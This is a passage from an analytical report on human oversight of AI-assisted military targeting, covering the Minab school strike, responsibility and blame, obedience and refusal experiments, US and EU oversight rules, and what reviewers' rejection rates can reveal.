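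Speed may still have made a difference. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated targets there. Before the attack on Iran, the administration demanded an overwhelming first blow, which the officials say shortened the time for finalising targets. Without Maven, Centcom might have had to choose between a shorter list and a later start. This is an inference, and nobody has published evidence that planners would have dropped the school from the list without the software.

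The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people. They said the US had failed to do everything feasible to check that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The investigators' report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. If the finding holds, blaming the software would not excuse the US, because an attacker has a duty to verify a target whatever tools he uses.

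The American findings remain secret. Investigators submitted their work in April, according to the June article in the Los Angeles Times. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that in October advisers to Hegseth were telling staff that the investigators' report would not come out before the midterm elections, while the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. For now, the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike rests on unnamed people's descriptions of an unpublished document.

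### When the crew overruled the machine

Distrusting the computer, as a supervisor might after reading about Minab, can also lead to deaths. In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues give the crew as an example of algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithms.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, may not quite have "identified" the airliner. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane climbing, while men in the ship's combat centre reported that it was descending towards them. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

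Having a human in charge did not prevent either disaster, because human judgement failed in both. The *Vincennes* crew would have done better to trust their instruments, and the staff at Centcom to doubt theirs. A general instruction to trust machines, or to distrust them, would therefore have prevented only one of the two disasters.

The pressure on the two groups also had different sources. The crew of the *Vincennes* thought the approaching airliner was an aircraft about to attack them, and they had minutes to respond and no way to delay it. The planners in Tampa were preparing an attack on a timetable set by their government, and somebody in Washington could have allowed another week to check the list.

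### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which an automated system fails and its human operator takes the blame, despite having barely controlled it. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In American targeting, the way responsibility is assigned can leave the operator with the blame for any fault that his commanders don't accept as their own. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects militaries to write rules that assign accidents with autonomous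 systems to commanders and operators, much as they do when a ship runs aground. Each position is defensible on its own, and officers shouldn't be able to excuse themselves by blaming the computer.

Devitt (2022) distinguishes three kinds of people involved in civilian deaths. *Bad apples* kill civilians deliberately. *Mad apples* have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. *Cooked apples* are good soldiers whose organisation has put them in a position where they can't use their own judgement, for instance because layers of software nudge or coerce them into agreeing with an algorithm. Devitt builds on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argued that armies tend to blame civilian deaths on a few individuals, even when the deaths result from rules, training and procedures.

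Devitt argues that a person deserves moral blame only if he knew the situation, was able to intervene, and made the decision freely. Someone who was badly informed is not to blame, unless he kept himself uninformed. In the Minab case, an officer who saw only a database entry reading "naval facility" would not meet the first condition. He might still be at fault if he could easily have looked at a recent picture and didn't. But other people determined whether he had time to look, so on Devitt's account much of the blame moves up to those who set the schedule and cut the review teams.

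The risk is that almost anyone in a large organisation can claim that it cooked them. One of the judges in Calley's appeal came close to making that claim for him, complaining that armies punish men for the compliance they have trained into them. Devitt's first condition limits the excuse. Calley could see that the people in front of him were unarmed, while none of the officials' accounts of Minab suggests that anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school.

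Devitt also predicts that society will punish operators after such incidents because it wants somebody to answer for them. That has not happened publicly in the Minab case so far. The officials describe many small decisions that added up, and Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to say what happened. An operator can become what Elish calls a crumple zone only once an organisation admits that something went wrong, so the publication of the inquiry will test the idea better than the silence before it.

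### What American policy requires of the human

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. A Pentagon official told CNN that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but this describes the department's practice better than the directive's wording.

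Kahn defends the flexible phrase, arguing that the right amount of human control depends on the task and is sometimes very little. When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep his hands off the stick because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than he would. He is still responsible for the aircraft. The example works well for a task that engineers have tested exhaustively, but it gives weaker support for reducing human control when staff don't know what the software can do, as some at Centcom apparently didn't.

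The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the opposite complaint. It argues that an operator can satisfy the directive by approving a recommendation he has only skimmed, and that a system might satisfy it without any human approval.

Much of the argument about wording may also be irrelevant to Maven, which recommends targets but isn't a weapon. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This suggests that lawmakers don't think the directive covers target lists adequately now. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Trump has meanwhile ordered an update of the policy. Tsotniashvili, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), warns that the executive branch can reinterpret,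 waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Pressing a button to approve a strike doesn't prove that the person examined the evidence, or had the time and information to find a mistake in it.

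A contributor to Small Wars Journal (2026) doubts, for a different reason, that final approval deserves so much attention. In the writer's example, a commander lets an autonomous system attack armoured vehicles for one hour, within set boundaries, under set rules and with a way to abort. The commander has already judged where, when and against whom to use force, so a second person clicking "approve" may add nothing. The writer accepts that final approval will sometimes be essential. The argument is persuasive for vehicles in an empty desert, but in a town the facts can change within the hour, and the person giving final approval may be the only one able to notice a school bus.

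A bipartisan bill introduced in July would require human oversight or approval for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The second requirement might not have protected the school in Minab, because the official targeting database is a non-AI source and it listed the site as a "naval facility". A check helps only if it uses evidence that doesn't contain the original mistake, such as a recent photograph.

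### What supervisors felt, and how often they refused

None of this reveals much about the psychology of the people who approved the targets. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the results have not been released. It is therefore impossible to say whether those people felt responsible, felt that Maven or a superior had decided for them, or did not realise there was anything to decide. The officials' claim that staff "relied too much" on Maven describes behaviour that could reflect a moral buffer, sincere confidence in good software, or exhaustion.

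The Gaza accounts include more about what reviewers thought, but that information comes from very few reviewers. An officer who was disturbed by the work has more reason to talk to a journalist than one who found it routine or was proud of it. The Israeli military also had its own reasons to describe its analysts as careful.

Refusals are even harder to find. When a supervisor rejects a target, there is no strike for a reporter or a UN team to investigate, so the public record contains only the approvals. Campo asked drone crews about strikes they had held back from, and 22 of them described such cases. Nobody seems to have published comparable interviews with people who review targets in Maven or Lavender, or any figure for how many recommendations they rejected. A low figure would be ambiguous, because reviewers would also seldom reject targets if the recommendations were good.

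The armed forces themselves may not be able to count how often their officers reject a machine's recommendation, because they may not know which strikes began with one. When the US military was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said, according to Hehir, that it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

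## What helps people refuse an order or challenge a machine?

There is little public record of rejected targets, but psychologists can count refusals in a laboratory if enough people refuse. Hardly anyone refused in Emilie Caspar's early shock experiments. Her team has since run versions with many more cases of *prosocial disobedience*, which means refusing an order so that someone else isn't harmed.

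### Who refuses?

*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of another person's hand. In each of two sessions, an experimenter's voice told them 80 times to send a shock and 40 times not to, and they chose which of two buttons to press. They earned five euro cents for every shock they sent. The person in the video worked for the researchers and received shocks too weak to hurt, but participants didn't know this.

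| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to shock in at least 10% of trials, first measure | 62% | 75% |
| Refused to shock in at least 10% of trials, second measure | 66% | 71% |
| Often gave shocks they had been told not to give | Nobody | 5 people |

The two measures come from separate sessions, one with time estimates and one with pain ratings. Every cadet refused at least once, and six refused more than 90% of the orders to shock. But the cadets refused less often overall than the civilians, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Judging by the paper's averages, the two groups together refused roughly 40% of orders to shock, compared with about 3% in Caspar's earlier experiments.

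The experimenter had told everyone, "you are not obliged to follow my instructions", and said that the decision was theirs. The team added this because nobody in the pilot studies had disobeyed in the scanner. People thought that refusing would spoil the research. The results therefore concern how people use permission to refuse, and we can't infer how many cadets would defy a superior who insisted.

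The comparison between the groups has another weakness. Civilians kept the five cents they earned for pressing the shock button, but cadets may not earn extra money during working hours, so the researchers gave theirs to a charity of the cadet's choice. The cadets therefore had less of a selfish reason to obey but a better excuse for doing so, and nobody can tell which mattered more.

Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for refusing. Cadets who refused more often gave more weight to morality (*r* = 0.62 and 0.55 in the two sessions), to their family upbringing (0.49 and 0.51) and to feeling bad for the victim (0.48 and 0.44). They also reported more guilt and sadness about the shocks they did give. Guilt and sadness were more closely linked to refusing among cadets than among civilians, and Tricoche and her colleagues suggest that cadets need an extra emotional push before they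 will disobey. They may be right, but participants who had just refused many orders also had good reason to describe themselves as moral and sensitive.

With so many refusals, the team could test whether a stronger sense of agency goes with resistance, which was not possible in Caspar's earlier military study. Cadets who judged the delay between their action and its result as shorter, the usual sign of a stronger sense of agency, refused more often (*r* = −0.43). But participants judged the delay as *longer* when they refused an order than when they obeyed one. If the measure is sound, they had a weaker sense of agency when they refused, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusing means taking back control. The team's Bayesian analysis of this second result was inconclusive.

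### Rwandans in two countries

*On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* (Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama, 2022) found a much larger difference between groups. It tested 144 students with Rwandan parents, 72 in Rwanda and 72 in Belgium, all born after the 1994 genocide. They took turns as the agent, who could be ordered to give a painful shock, and the victim, who received it. The group in Rwanda refused 3.66% of the orders to shock, and the group in Belgium refused 36.26%.

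In the experiment's three versions, participants earned money for each shock, earned nothing, or earned money for each shock and were told explicitly that they were free to decide. Refusal rates did not differ reliably between the versions. With 24 people per version in each country, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, and all participants had signed a form saying they would be paid whatever they did. Still, the result suggests that permission to refuse may not be enough. Most of the policemen at Józefów also had permission and did not refuse.

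Several things distinguished the individuals who refused more:

- Their brains responded more strongly to the sight of someone else's pain.
- They felt more responsible for what they did.
- They showed less of a brain rhythm linked to attention after hearing an order to shock.
- They were less deferential to authority.
- They thought their families had suffered more in the genocide.

Most of these don't explain the gap between the two countries. The two groups felt equally responsible, and the evidence for a difference in their responses to pain was mostly inconclusive. However, the brain rhythm after an order was stronger in Rwanda. Caspar and colleagues interpret a strong rhythm as a sign of close attention to the authority's voice. The difference might partly be due to the room, where heavy rain and crows on a metal roof sometimes made the recordings hard to hear.

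The link between responsibility and refusal is the most useful finding for preventing wrongful obedience, but participants rated their responsibility only after the task. Refusing may have made them more comfortable accepting responsibility, because a person who has spared the victim has less to answer for. Time estimates did not predict refusal in this study, although more than half the participants could not make them reliably.

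### Can training change what soldiers do?

Armies can train their soldiers, though they can't choose them by family history. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of moral injury among police, firefighters and paramedics, cites work that found Western armies' ethics training ineffective because it concentrated on theory and rules. It also cites a survey in which more than 28% of American soldiers and 31% of marines in Iraq said they had faced ethical situations they didn't know how to handle.

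*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed training that the US Army gave soldiers in Iraq in the winter of 2007–08. Surveys had found that about one soldier in seven admitted to damaging property needlessly, and the general commanding a division in central Iraq wanted that to change. His staff prepared a 60-to-90-minute session based on clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had discussed the scenes in a small group with their own commander.

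The researchers compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first sample answered an anonymous survey before the training, three to four months into the deployment. The second answered three to four months after the training.

| What soldiers reported | Before (397 people) | After (421 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
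| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

Most of these changes are too large to be due to chance, though the fall in hitting and kicking could be (*p* = 0.093). After the training, more than a third of the soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

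The study had no untrained group for comparison, and all the figures depend on what soldiers chose to report. Their leaders had just told them which answers were wanted. But anonymity should have reduced the pressure to give those answers. Soldiers also reported seeing less mistreatment by others, which they had less reason to hide than their own.

Differences in combat exposure also complicate the comparison. After adjustment for other influences, each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds of damaging property or hitting a noncombatant by about 7%, so ten points would nearly double them (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). Warner and colleagues argue that conduct should have worsened without the training, because the second group had seen more combat. But the combat questions seem to have covered the whole deployment, while the later questions about misconduct covered only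 the previous three months. About half of each group had been attacked or ambushed at some point, although the second group had been in Iraq roughly three times as long. The fighting may therefore have slowed, which would explain some of the improvement.

No one asked these soldiers about refusing an order, either. The training used obedience for a good purpose. Leaders made clear what they expected, and their men seem to have complied. That would be little help to a new soldier whose patrol commander tells him to shoot a prisoner. *Battlefield ethics training* proposes building ethical scenarios into demanding field exercises, and cites a recommendation that the scenarios be morally ambiguous. An exercise could also include a plainly unlawful order from a trusted leader, so instructors could see who refuses instead of relying on what soldiers say.

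### What serving troops say they would refuse

In June 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders and described the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025). Only 9% said they would obey any order, another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. The 80% in the headline appears to be everyone else, so it is a generous measure of how many troops understand the duty to disobey unlawful orders.

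Describing an unlawful order in one's own words is harder. Just over 40% of the troops gave specific examples, and 26% mentioned harming civilians. About a quarter wrote only in general terms, saying, for instance, that they must disobey "obviously wrong" or "obviously criminal" orders. More of them appealed to international law than to American law, and some expected new laws to make illegal orders legal.

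More troops recognised a general duty to disobey than said they would refuse a particular order. Between a third and a half were willing to disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Troops were more willing to disobey if the researchers first made them think about the law. Of those who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had already answered questions about the duty to disobey. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points.

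A reminder takes little effort, and a change of thirteen points is worth having. But some respondents may have realised which answer the researchers hoped for, and more than half still said they would drop the bomb. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the survey, calls it a "murkier question" whether troops would really disobey.

Senior officers also claim some freedom to refuse orders. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience and Resignation* describes an anonymous survey of 221 officers at three American war colleges. Most thought officers should use their own moral discretion when necessary. The respondents made up only 18.4% of the students, and those with strong views on dissent may have been more likely to reply.

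Some troops in the 2025 survey said they would confront a superior. Others would ask questions, create a diversion, go absent without leave or become "violently ill". Indirect methods like these helped some German policemen avoid killing, but someone who claims to be ill doesn't tell anyone else that the order is wrong. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, cited by The Conversation, studied real cases of troops disobeying illegal orders. She found that people who refuse are most effective when they do so openly, but that even indirect disobedience makes it easier for others to disobey. Refusing peers had the same effect in Milgram's laboratory.

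### What refusing could cost: the boat strikes

American forces have attacked small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific since September 2025. The government says the boats carry drugs. By 27 October 2026, Just Security had counted 72 strikes and 243 people killed, including 23 missing and presumed dead, according to the Substack post *The Pattern Is the Point*. The families of two Trinidadians killed in the strikes are suing, and say the two were fishermen and farm workers.

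The Trump administration maintains that the strikes are lawful because, in its view, the United States is in an armed conflict with drug-trafficking organisations it has designated as terrorist groups. Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, rejected the argument that this designation gives the US a right to use force in self-defence. *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Saul found reasonable grounds to believe the strikes were murders under international law and that the campaign could amount to crimes against humanity.

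Saul's conclusion does not bind any court, but it matters directly to the soldiers. Anyone tried for crimes against humanity under the Rome Statute could not plead superior orders. However, the United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, and an American court-martial would ask whether an ordinary person would have known the order was unlawful. That is difficult to answer when the government and a UN expert disagree.

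A particular strike can be easier to judge than the whole campaign. The first attack, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people, allegedly including two survivors of a first hit who died in a second. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, so a soldier could accept that the campaign was an armed conflict and still have to refuse an order to fire on survivors in the water.

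On 18 November 2025, a group of senators and representatives who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video stressing that troops must refuse unlawful orders. POGO's *Refusing Unlawful Orders* records that the president accused them of sedition and that the Defense Department began investigating one of the senators. Katie Couric Media's *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law?* reports that another of the lawmakers, Senator Elissa Slotkin, had heard from serving troops worried about their liability for actions such as the boat strikes.

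A soldier in that position would normally ask a military lawyer. NBC reported that a senior military lawyer at US Southern Command, which covers the Caribbean, warned before the first strike that such attacks "could amount to extrajudicial killings". His superiors overruled him, according to the report. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that any Pentagon lawyer who knew about the operations had raised concerns with lawyers in the chain of command. If NBC's report is accurate, a soldier who assumed that somebody had checked the order would have been correct, but would not have known that the lawyer objected.

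Campbell points out that refusing an order the military considers lawful can bring immediate punishment and end a career. A prosecution for obeying would come years later, if at all. Maurer (2026), in *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*, regards the strikes as illegal and discusses how a future administration might decide whom to charge. But Huber, in *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?*, writes that the Justice Department has reportedly drafted a legal opinion supporting immunity for the troops involved. Immunity would remove much of the risk of obeying while leaving the risk of refusing unchanged. The best argument for immunity is that it would protect junior people from being punished for decisions made far above them.

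Before judging an officer, Huber, a retired Army Reserve colonel, would want to know whether the officer had a real chance to say no. By this he means accurate facts, honest legal advice and room to speak up. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force special operator who later assessed civilian harm for the Pentagon, told Campbell that anyone in the targeting process can object to a strike. In a planned attack, those people could include intelligence staff, controllers, commanders and lawyers. But an Air Force veteran quoted in the same article said a helicopter's door gunner might know "barely anything" except that he was going after drug traffickers, which would give him little basis for objecting.

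### What would help a supervisor say no?

Someone who checks a machine's recommendations needs the same things as the door gunner, and enough time to use them. Designers and commanders could provide several kinds of help, but researchers have tested few of them directly in experiments.

| Kind of help | What the experiments with supervisors found |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Hurried cadets and officers felt slightly less responsible, but time pressure did not make them follow bad advice more often |
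| Visible evidence | People who could look at an aircraft again followed wrong advice less often than people who relied on memory, but these were separate experiments |
| A judgement recorded before the machine's | Participants in several experiments answered first and many still switched, but no group saw the machine's answer first |
| More than one usable action | Tested directly: people with only one permitted action felt less responsible |
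| Real authority to stop the system | No direct test |
| Protection for people who stop it | No direct test |

Having supervisors record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation could help even if they then change it. A commander could see how often the software changed their minds and whether the changes were for the better. If supervisors see the recommendation first, nobody can tell whether they agreed with it or just accepted it. A simple experiment could test this by randomly assigning officers to record their judgement before or after seeing the recommendation, then comparing how many wrong recommendations each group approves.

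The one direct test, a drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, shows how safety and responsibility can conflict. People with a single permitted action chose correctly more often in the first nine emergencies, and decided faster, than people with two, four or six. They could hardly choose wrongly, because the software had removed every wrong choice. Reducing the choices from six to four or two did not make people more accurate or faster. The single-action arrangement was the safest, but the human contributed almost nothing to it, and it was safe only while the software was right.

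Authority to stop a system matters only if people believe they can use it. Some of the drone crew members Joseph Campo interviewed presumably did not, since they tried to avoid killing and hid this from their superiors. A supervisor who rejects a target may delay an operation his commander wants to begin. He is more likely to reject one if doing so is an ordinary part of the job and nobody counts it against him when the target turns out to be genuine.

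Some automated systems act too fast for anyone to follow, and others act so slowly that people stop paying attention. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that commanders could decide in advance what a system may do. They would record this in an *advance control directive*, modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before signing, commanders would work with the system in exercises and in simulations that slow down its fast decisions and speed up its slow ones.

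This would let people deliberate when they have time, and it would leave a record of who authorised what. Devitt proposes the idea but reports no test of it. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient's directive covers his own body, while a commander's would cover other people's lives. Even a careful directive can be out of date by the time the system acts, as the database entry for the school in Minab was.

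### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, which include some of those used in hiring, policing and border control. Companies that build such a system must design it so that its supervisor can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
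- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

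The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amending law. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army would therefore not break Article 14 by buying targeting software that no supervisor had time to check.

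Even for civilian systems, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for a decision, require supervisors to record their own judgement first, or protect an employee whose employer resents the delay. Faas and colleagues think a system might satisfy the law's requirement for human involvement even if the supervisor can only approve or ignore its recommendation, although they don't think pseudo-choices should count.

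### What a rejection rate can reveal

Simple arithmetic can sometimes disprove an organisation's claim that its supervisors catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are wrong, and the supervisor rejects 2%. Even if all 20 rejections were correct, at least 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations went through.

The true share of errors that supervisors catch is probably lower, because they also reject good recommendations. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* the share supervisors reject, and *p* the share of rejections that are correct, supervisors catch *rp*/*e* of the errors.

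| Share of rejections that were correct | Errors caught | Error rate among approved recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 of 100 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 10 of 100 | 9.2% |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 2 of 100 | 10.0% |

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 20. Even if all 20 were wrong, 80 of the 980 approved recommendations would still be wrong, so review would lower the error rate only from 10% to 8.2%. The 10% matches Israeli officers' disputed account of the Lavender targeting system, and the 2% rejection rate is invented.

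A low rejection rate can mean that supervisors are careless or that the machine is rarely wrong. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, a supervisor who rejected 2% could have caught every error. To interpret the rate, an organisation has to know how often the machine is wrong, and it can't learn that from the supervisors' decisions. It could have independent analysts check a random sample, or slip in recommendations it knows to be false and count how many the supervisors approve. It would also need to record which decisions began with a machine's recommendation.
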